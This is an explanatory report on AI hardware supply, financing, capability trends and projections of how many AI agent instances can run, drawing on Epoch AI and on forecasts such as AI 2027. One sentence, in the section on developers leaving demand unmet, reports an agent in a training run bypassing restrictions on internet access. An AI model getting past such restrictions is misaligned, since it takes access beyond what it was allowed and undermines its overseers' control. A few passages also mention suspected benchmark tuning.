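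> growth in hardware customers pay for = growth in revenue × growth in computing power per dollar

Assuming that the two companies spend a constant share of revenue on inference, their 4.7-fold revenue growth paid for about 7 times as much computing power, because each dollar bought 49% more. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, so paid use at these companies grew about twice as fast. Part of that growth came from taking a larger share of the market, and some chips went to these companies instead of to other users.

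Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this pattern the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. As computing gets cheaper, use grows faster than the price falls, so total spending rises. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't prove that lower prices caused the growth. Models also became able to do new kinds of work, and more people learned to use them.

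New abilities can also increase the hardware needed for each task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, lets models do new tasks largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. The first models to manage a task may need a great deal of computation, even if the cost then falls quickly. According to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, the research firm Gartner expects the inference cost of a process run by agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models.

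Epoch AI's May comparison avoids some of these complications by holding model size fixed. If large models become scarce, everyday users can move to smaller ones that perform as well as the large models of a year or two earlier. The number of instances could then keep growing during a shortage. Many more small models would run, and access to the largest would be limited to work such as coding, where customers will pay more.

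### From revenue to capital spending to chips

Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which developers use to make better AI. The loop can run faster than revenue alone would allow because investors lend against the revenue they expect.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to spend $50 billion on American datacentres and chips, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. By the following August, investors had committed nearly $50 billion in loans.

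About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if it defaults. Broadcom, which sells the systems, guarantees most of the debt. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee has a higher interest rate, 8.5% compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion, partly because it is repaid last.

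Another $15.2 billion is for five datacentres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, which Anthropic will use through the cloud company Fluidstack. Google covers some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out $24 billion by summer 2027. So capacity based on late-2025 expectations of demand will still be arriving well over a year later, however demand has changed since.

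Epoch AI concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to limit leading developers in the near term. The evidence is fairly strong because investors committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged. But the guarantees expose suppliers to their customers' financial trouble. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would sell fewer chips just as it had to cover unpaid leases.

Axios put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion in 2026 and said this still wasn't enough to meet demand. Their spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Stewart. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter. After that, faster growth would require savings, loans or new revenue.

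The largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. Together, these trends explain why the amount of computing power sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). To sustain that growth, total capital spending would have to rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $2.9 trillion in 2028, unless computing power per dollar improves faster.

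### Who gets the capacity

Only part of the world's AI hardware runs leading models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI published estimates for five developers, with wide margins of error.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
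|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The median estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51% of the 12 to 16 million then in operation. The rest probably run smaller developers' models, open models, image and video generators, scientific models, and the systems that select posts and advertisements on social networks. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their leading AI laboratories may use only about half of that share.

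Developers also need chips to create new models. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so inference made up about 40% of the combined total.

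If all five developers used half their chips for inference, about 3 million H100-equivalents were serving their models at the end of 2025. That is roughly a fifth of the world's operating stock under most assumptions about installation delays, and close to the 20% that Li and Bye assumed would serve paying customers. Any estimate that assumes every chip was running instances of leading models would therefore be too high by a factor of about four or five for that date.

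These estimates leave out some instances run by cloud companies. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips. Josh You thinks that including them would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. Since the addition is all inference, it would also raise the inference share from 50% to 60%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI stopped receiving a share of revenue from this service in April 2026, so OpenAI's accounts are now a poor guide to how many instances of its models are running.

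A developer can serve more users by moving chips from research to inference. Raising the inference share from 50 to 75% would increase the number of instances it runs by half, but it can do this only once, and doing so would slow progress on its next model. In a shortage, the developer has to weigh revenue now against a better model later. Cutting research for long is risky because competitors keep releasing new models.

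### When the largest developers run out of room

So far, leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. It has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year.

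In Josh You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start out using 20% of the world's computing power. If their computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The world's stock has recently been growing more slowly than threefold a year. If it grew 2.5-fold, they would reach 80% in about three years. They would probably find it harder to gain share before then, because Google, Meta and other companies need chips too.

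Once the largest developers can no longer increase their share of the industry's computing capacity, the number of instances of their models can grow only as fast as that capacity, unless they make serving more efficient. For their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, total spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or more than 6% of the world's current economic output. Josh You considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

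Growth in the number of instances would slow rather than stop, since the stock of chips keeps growing even when spending is flat.

Developers can also choose to leave demand unmet. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Agents can do little without tools, so such a pause can stop a model's agents even when chips and customers are plentiful. The total number of instances may fall much less, because the same chips can serve older models in the meantime.

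## Whether capability keeps rising within one training paradigm

Forecasting how many instances will run requires judging how good the models will be. Better models can take on more tasks, which raises demand. But they may also be larger, so the same chips can run fewer instances, or write more for each task, which keeps each instance busy for longer. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by about 14 points a year, more than twice the earlier rate. That record covers only two years, and progress will probably slow if developers can no longer increase their spending on training so quickly.

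Ability affects the number of instances through the number and length of the tasks people delegate:

> running instances = tasks started per hour × hours each task keeps an instance running

Suppose a company starts 1,000 tasks an hour, and each keeps an instance writing for six minutes. On average, 100 instances are running at once. A better model then makes jobs that take an hour of writing worth delegating, and the company starts 200 of those an hour as well. The average number of running instances triples to 300, although the company starts only 20% more tasks.

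### What counts as a training paradigm

A training paradigm is a general recipe for making models. In the current one, developers pretrain a model by having it predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. They then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers. The finished model writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first of these "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

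No agreed test separates a new paradigm from a refinement of the old one, but it helps to ask whether developers could have achieved the same gain by spending more on the stages they already had. Mixture-of-experts models and compressed caches are refinements, because they lower the cost of the same kind of training and use. Large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks looks more like a new paradigm, because it gave developers another way to use computation to improve ability. A new paradigm should also produce a jump or a change of slope in the data that the old trend did not predict.

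The next paradigm might be models that keep learning after release. Today's models seem to be poor at this. Stewart describes EBR-bench, a test by Epoch AI in which models play a complex board game and struggle to learn from experience.

Continual learning could invalidate estimates of datacentre capacity, because they assume that instances share weights. A GB200 rack can run about 800 instances of Kimi K2.6 with cached contexts of 128,000 tokens, all using one copy of the weights. If each instance changed its own weights as it learned, the rack would have room for at most 26 copies. Operators could probably store only each instance's changes to the weights, which would take much less space, but the existing figures for instances per chip still wouldn't apply.

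### Where the gains come from

Developers first learned to predict the gains from pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training computation grows:

> prediction error ∝ (training computation)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the error by about 11%, so steady gains need exponential growth in computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would cut the error by about 8% a year. The formula does not predict which new tasks a model can do once its error has fallen.

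*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher after training on more text with about the same computation. Chinchilla also needs a quarter as much arithmetic per token, so a chip could run more instances of the better model.

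Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve. Khatri and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of one AI chip's time) on experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

> gain = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computation)^steepness)

The midpoint is the amount of computation that gives half the largest possible gain. With a steepness of 1, ten times that amount gives 91% of the gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so adding computation to the same recipe eventually achieves very little. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the earlier part of a training run and successfully predicted its course up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Many changes to the method only helped the model approach the ceiling faster, but using a larger model or letting the model reason at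 greater length raised the ceiling.

A finished model can also do better if it uses more computation on each answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored about 2 to 3 points above the ordinary versions on Epoch AI's index, equal to roughly two months of progress at the recent rate.

Longer thinking increases the number of instances running at once. At 35 tokens a second, an instance that writes 1,000 tokens finishes in half a minute, while one that writes 100,000 runs for 48 minutes. If every user switched from the short answer to the long one, the same number of questions would keep about 100 times as many instances running.

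Better training methods can produce gains without any extra computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Moonshot's Kimi models show how much a model can improve without growing:

| Model | Release | Score on Epoch AI's index | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
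| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 2.8 trillion |

From K2 to K2.6, the score rose 10 points in nine months, nearly as fast as the best score in the world, while the number of weights stayed about the same. A rack could therefore run about as many instances of K2.6 as of K2 if their requests were the same length, but K2.6's are longer because it reasons at length before answering, which the original K2 did not do. Part of the rise may come from tuning for tests, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among open models.

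### How fast ability has risen

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind it, which fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. It can then compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard ones. Epoch AI says the index draws on 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

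By this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has been steady since. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A later analysis with data up to September 2026 groups the models by type instead of date, and gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The 14-point figure comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of 13 reasoning models that each set a record on release, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

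GPT-6 Astra provides a test of that line because OpenAI released it in September 2026, after Epoch AI had collected the data. The line predicted a best score of about 165 at that point, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI. One model is limited evidence, but its score gives no sign that progress had begun to slow.

Small differences on the index mean little, since Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when new results arrive. Around the start of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but by September GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. The index still had the same two fixed points in mid-November 2026, although Epoch AI says it may revisit them. Changing them would alter the number of points gained per year without any change in the models.

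METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in this measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024. By April 2026, the longest horizon had reached about 17 hours, according to Globaia's dashboard. Globaia adds that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR's tests contain too few tasks that long, so the time horizon can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring.

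When the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months and grows sevenfold in a year. METR's horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The index also depends on a choice of scale. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The post also points out that people create benchmarks in response to what models can do. Usefulness and demand therefore may not grow linearly even if the index does.

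Progress has probably been slower on work that computers can't check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures and found it in three, all of which mainly cover programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

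### Whether 2024 began a new paradigm

If the speed-up came from a new paradigm, older data are little help in judging how far the present one can go. To see what best explained the speed-up, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following months. Across the three measures that sped up, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

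In the September data, the line for reasoning models begins nearly 5 points above the other line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A change of paradigm should produce a sudden jump followed by a steeper slope.

The dates don't fit perfectly, though. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of faster growth in METR's time horizons in February or March 2024, about six months before o1-preview. Several models that did not reason at length were already on the faster trend.

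The scores of non-reasoning models on Epoch AI's index support this objection. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with one almost as fast as the reasoning era. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead in 2023 that other developers needed a year to catch up, and each of these scores is uncertain by several points. But reasoning models can't fully explain a speed-up that began before their release.

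Epoch AI says the division is not clean, because several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and their models began to write long reasoning and use more computation on each answer. The change still meets the test for a new paradigm fairly well, since developers gained a new way to use computation and capability then rose above the old trend. The record since September 2024 is the best evidence about the present paradigm. Adding earlier years would make the record longer, but the forecast would then include the effect of a jump that may never happen again.

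Two years is a short record, and conditions early in that period may have been unusually favourable. Developers began with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it many times over without greatly increasing the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of that cost, another such increase would raise the total much more.

### Whether the gains will slow

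Ord makes this argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). From charts that OpenAI published with o1, he estimated that the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in computation through reinforcement learning as through longer thinking. An improvement that takes 100 times as much thinking would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That was affordable while reinforcement learning was a small part of the training cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concludes that scaling up reinforcement learning is close to its practical limit.

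The best score on the index rose from 150 to 166 in the 11 months to September 2026, so the costs he describes had not slowed progress by then. They could still slow it later, as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget. A stronger reply is that his estimate comes from one early model, and methods have improved since. Khatri and colleagues' results support both sides, because they found a ceiling for each recipe but also ways to raise it.

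Growth in computing power is the more certain limit, because leading developers can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips for long. Suppose training computation eventually grows only 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales, instead of fivefold, and each doubling of computation adds a fixed number of points, as the scaling laws loosely suggest. If improvement in methods slowed in proportion, the index would rise by about 8 points a year instead of 14. If methods kept improving at Ho and colleagues' rate, it would rise by about 10.

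Those figures are only illustrations, but they show that slower growth in computing power need not stop progress. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since developers can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a broader reason to expect a slowdown. When ChatGPT appeared, chipmakers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and factories could switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved onto computers. AI companies could grow quickly by using what others had built. They can't use the same reserves again, so more of their growth will have to come from new factories and new data.

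Developers may already be running short of training text. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that they would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases this shortage because the model learns from attempts it generates itself. However, this method still needs tasks with reliable checks, which are easier to write for code than for management or design.

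Some critics think the training paradigm itself limits capability. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text teaches them too little about how the physical world works. Recent results weaken this argument a little. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for robots, and could do some physical tasks it had never trained on. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and a simulation is much simpler than a real environment. Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, the number of instances could still grow for years, because a model doesn't need to understand the physical world to repair software or check invoices.

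The success of larger models is good evidence that the current training paradigm still works. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* cites an early tester, Dan Shipper, who heard from Anthropic's staff that the model was simply the company's largest, with nothing special about its architecture. Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points more on Epoch AI's index than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate. It also set a record on a test of factual knowledge, and among open models such gains usually go with size. Tuning for benchmarks, which some users suspected, is a less likely explanation for broad knowledge than for a high score on one coding test.

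AI may also speed up its own development. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR recently estimated that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. This could partly offset the slowdown in the growth of computing power, though researchers will still need chips for their experiments.

The evidence favours continued capability gains in the near term, and after that a slower rate is more likely than a faster one. The reasons to expect a slowdown are mostly about cost, so it should be gradual. Faster progress remains possible, because in Epoch AI's comparison several curves that steepen over time predicted the data nearly as well as the straight lines did.

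### How better models change the demand for instances

If 5 points still correspond to a doubling, a gain of 14 points a year would make the longest tasks that models can manage seven times as long after a year. The limit would rise from 16 hours to about 110, or nearly three working weeks. If agents write in proportion to the length of the task, each of these longest tasks would keep instances running for seven times as long. For a fixed number of tasks, total demand would probably grow less than sevenfold, since most tasks people delegate are shorter than the limit.

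At 8 to 10 points a year, the limit on task length would instead grow three- to fourfold each year. After two years, tasks could be 9 to 16 times as long, compared with about 50 times at the faster rate. Even the slower rate would keep adding new kinds of work for instances to do.

If capability stopped rising, growth in demand would depend on more people adopting the models and on lower prices making minor tasks worthwhile. Developers would still learn to do the same work with fewer tokens and smaller models. Each task would then need less running time, so the number of instances could level off even as the number of tasks grew.

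Better models don't always write more. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 often beats earlier models even when set to think much less than they do. Customers who want the same quality can therefore use less running time, though those who want the best possible answer may use more.

Larger models use more hardware per instance, but how much more depends on the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running a set of tests cost twice as much with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.8, for a 5.7% better result. Anthropic also charged twice as much per token for Fable 5, so the two models probably used about the same number of tokens. If the price difference reflected hardware use, the same chips could run only about half as many instances of Fable 5 as of Opus 4.8.

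The loss of instances can be smaller for agents with long cached contexts. On a GB200 rack writing 35 tokens a second for each user, reading Kimi K2.6's weights takes about 3 of the 28.6 milliseconds in each decode step, and reading Kimi K3's would take about 8. If both models had caches of the same size, the rack could run about 600 instances of K3 instead of 800 of K2.6, a quarter fewer, with a gain of 6 points of ability. The loss would be larger if K3 needs more cache per token or if memory is already full of waiting agents.

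Prices can fall soon after a larger model appears. In June 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. By November, the more capable Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40, and it generated text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. At that speed, up to 23% fewer running instances can produce the same output in the same time.

Most instances probably won't run the largest model. Anthropic recommends the smaller Opus 5.5, at a medium thinking level, for most tasks, and the still smaller Haiku 5.5 for simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting messages. A forecast that assumed every instance ran Fable would therefore underestimate how many instances the chips could run and overestimate how much work each could do.

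## Projecting the number of instances

A projection takes the number of instances at one date and multiplies it by the growth in each thing that the number depends on. For capacity, the formula is:

> growth in instances = growth in operating hardware × change in inference share × gain in serving efficiency ÷ growth in resources per agent

Suppose a company's stock of working chips triples in a year, and it raises the share it uses for inference from 50% to 60%. Better software lets each chip serve 1.5 times as many agents, but each agent needs twice as much hardware because contexts are longer and the model is larger. The company can then run 3 × 1.2 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 2.7 times as many agents. A forecast of how many agents it will actually run also has to include the change in utilisation.

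For Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and their successors, the formula gives roughly 40 to 165 million long-context agents at the end of 2027, compared with 14 million two years earlier. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much hardware each agent will need.

### Counting each improvement once

The terms of the formula can overlap. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agent-serving capacity grew 4.6-fold and peak computing power 2.6-fold, so other hardware improvements account for the remaining factor of 1.8. A forecaster can use 4.6 as the hardware term, or 2.6 for hardware and 1.8 for serving efficiency. Multiplying 4.6 by another 1.8 for better chips counts the same improvement twice, which gives about 8-fold annual growth and roughly triples a two-year projection.

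According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index doesn't account for software maturity or the efficiency of particular models, so gains in either can go into the efficiency term.

Using prices to project the number of instances can also lead to double counting. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, partly because a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. Multiplying that fall by the growth in H100-equivalents therefore counts the cheaper hardware twice. A smaller model that does the same work can be counted as better serving efficiency or as fewer resources per agent, but not both.

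### From 14 million agents to 165 million

The projection starts from Epoch AI's May 2026 ceiling of 14.3 million agents for requests of 128,000 tokens. That ceiling assumes that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 was serving users, so the share of chips used for inference can't rise.

Epoch AI estimated that computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Long requests could grow at closer to the higher rate for a while, but whichever resource grows more slowly eventually sets the limit. In Epoch AI's model, 3.4-fold growth fitted long and short requests about equally well. With the model and context length fixed, two years of growth give:

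> 14.3 million × 3.4 × 3.4 = 165 million agents

If each agent's needs double every year, the same chips can run only a quarter as many, or about 41 million.

The doubling is an assumption, because nobody has published a trend for how much hardware an agent needs. The amount does seem to be rising, though. Quilici and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that long agent sessions had come to dominate the inference traffic of commercial services, and newer models such as Kimi K3 are often larger than the ones they replace.

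The 3.4-fold rate may also be too high. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would give 89 million agents instead of 165 million. The capacity of newly sold chips to serve agents has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, but that rate will probably fall. So 165 million is closer to the top than the middle of the plausible range for Blackwell chips and their successors. Including all other AI chips might raise the estimate by a factor of 1.6.

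Epoch AI's October estimate of 33 to 171 million frontier agents covers nearly the same range. The agreement is weak evidence for either estimate, because both come from Epoch AI and depend on the same expansion of chip and memory production. If memory makers deliver less than expected, both will be too high.

The two estimates also describe different agents. The 165 million are instances of Kimi K2.6 that process every request from scratch. A closed model might need 3.75 times as much hardware, which would lower the number to 44 million. Keeping contexts in the cache would then raise it to about 120 million. Either correction could be badly wrong.

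Far fewer instances would actually be running. If all the world's token traffic in early 2026 had come from long coding sessions, about 1.1 million instances would have been running, or 8% of the capacity of 14 million. At the same ratio, about 13 million instances would be running with a capacity of 165 million, and about 3 million with a capacity of 41 million. The ratio will rise if demand keeps growing faster than capacity.

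### If chip growth slows

Chip supply could grow more slowly. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Patel expects ASML, which makes the lithography machines, to be the main constraint by 2030. The table shows what happens if hardware only doubles each year.

| Hardware growth per year | Needs of each agent | Agents, end of 2026 | Agents, end of 2027 |
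|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | Unchanged | 49 million | 165 million |
| 3.4-fold | Double every year | 24 million | 41 million |
| 2-fold | Unchanged | 29 million | 57 million |
| 2-fold | Double every year | 14 million | 14 million |

In the last row, the number of agents doesn't change in two years. All the new hardware goes to the existing agents, each of which comes to use four times as much computing power and memory.

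Twofold growth is already too low an estimate for 2026, because the world's stock of chips had probably more than doubled by September. With 3.4-fold growth in 2026 and twofold growth in 2027, the chips could run 97 million agents if each agent's needs stay the same, or 24 million if those needs double each year.

Over two years, the slower chip growth divides the projected number of agents by 2.9, and the yearly doubling of agents' needs divides it by 4. The two effects would be equal if needs grew 1.7-fold a year. Moving chips from research to inference matters less, since it might give a one-time increase of 50% in the number of agents.

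The choice of model matters far more than any of these, given the 11- to 58-fold gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and frontier models in Epoch AI's October estimate. A forecast therefore has to specify the model and the context length.

### AI 2027's compute forecast

The compute forecast in AI 2027, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, combines all the steps for one imagined company. It starts with the world's chips, which it projects will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. That is about 2.25-fold growth a year, from a 1.35-fold improvement in chip efficiency and a 1.65-fold increase in production.

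Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production. He assumed the output of each would double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He expected a shortage of wafers to slow production growth to 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With the same improvement in efficiency, the computing power sold each year would then grow about 1.7-fold, slower than the twofold case above.

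So far, the world has built chips faster than Dean forecast:

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | A little over 50 million, on trend |
| Leading company's average in 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 1 million |

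The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025. Dean's starting figure for the world was too high and his growth rate too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. For the world total to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, chipmakers would need to sell about 12 million H100-equivalents a quarter. The trend gives roughly that figure for the last quarter of 2026, so the forecast would still be about right if sales stopped growing now.

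Spending and revenue have also grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast $600 billion of spending on AI datacentres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put capital spending on AI at approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. Dean also expected the leading company to reach annualised revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in August, so at least one of them had already passed $50 billion.

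Dean projects that the leading company's share of the world's chips will rise to 15 to 20% by the end of 2027, giving it about 15 million H100-equivalents. The company would use 6% of them, or nearly a million, to run AIs that do research.

The projected number of copies depends on a hypothetical chip that Dean made up for the forecast. He assumes the company will have 10,000 of these specialised inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. A model with 10 trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes of one chip's memory. After setting some aside for other purposes, the remaining memory would hold the caches of 440 agents, each with 20,000 tokens of context and writing 45 tokens a second.

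The company could also spread each copy of the weights over ten chips and use it to serve only ten agents. Each agent would then write 1,350 tokens a second, but a thousand chips would run 1,000 agents instead of 440,000. Dean chose a point between these extremes. His summary gives about a million copies at 500 words a second, or 50 times human thinking speed. His detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 40% of the total output in his summary.

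This part of the forecast has much less support than the chip totals. Dean says his estimates of how the company divides its computing power are exploratory, and that the later sections depend on the scenario's rapid progress in AI. He also assumes short contexts. The median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions was about seven times as long. If caches grew in proportion, each chip would hold about 60 agents instead of 440.

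The use of agents inside AI companies also seems to be well behind the forecast. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean forecasts 300,000 copies writing 230 tokens a second each, or 69 million tokens a second. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform in August 2026. Even if all of them had written nonstop at 35 tokens a second, their output would have been 66 times smaller than Dean's figure. They probably spend most of their time waiting, which would make the true gap larger. Anthropic has other platforms and fewer chips than Dean's imagined company, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

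### MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold growth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives a much higher growth rate. A forum post restating the paper's argument, *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, includes two calculations.

The computing power used for training grows fivefold a year. Better algorithms make it three times as effective each year, and improvements after training add another factor of three. Together, these have the same effect on AI ability as increasing training computation 45-fold a year.

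The other calculation is about numbers. The hardware used for inference grows 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls tenfold:

> 2.5 × 10 = 25-fold growth in the AI population per year

Newer data mostly support the inputs. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world's AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and growth has since slowed to about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI measured a 13-fold annual fall in cost, a little faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold. Other methods give slower declines, and Epoch AI has also reported declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Training computation is still growing about fivefold a year.

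The calculation counts cheaper hardware twice, because it helps explain both why costs fall and why companies can install 2.5 times as much hardware each year. Computing power per dollar rises 49% a year, so dividing by 1.49 to correct for this lowers the growth from 25-fold to about 17-fold.

Even the corrected rate is far above the 3.4-fold growth used for the 14 million agents, mainly because the 3.4-fold rate assumes the model stays the same, while MacAskill and Moorhouse hold the level of ability fixed and let the model that provides it become smaller and cheaper. After two years at 17-fold growth, 14.3 million agents would become about 4 billion, each about as capable as Kimi K2.6. Most companies won't want that many agents with two-year-old abilities and will use some of the savings to run better models, so the number of agents running the best models should grow much more slowly.

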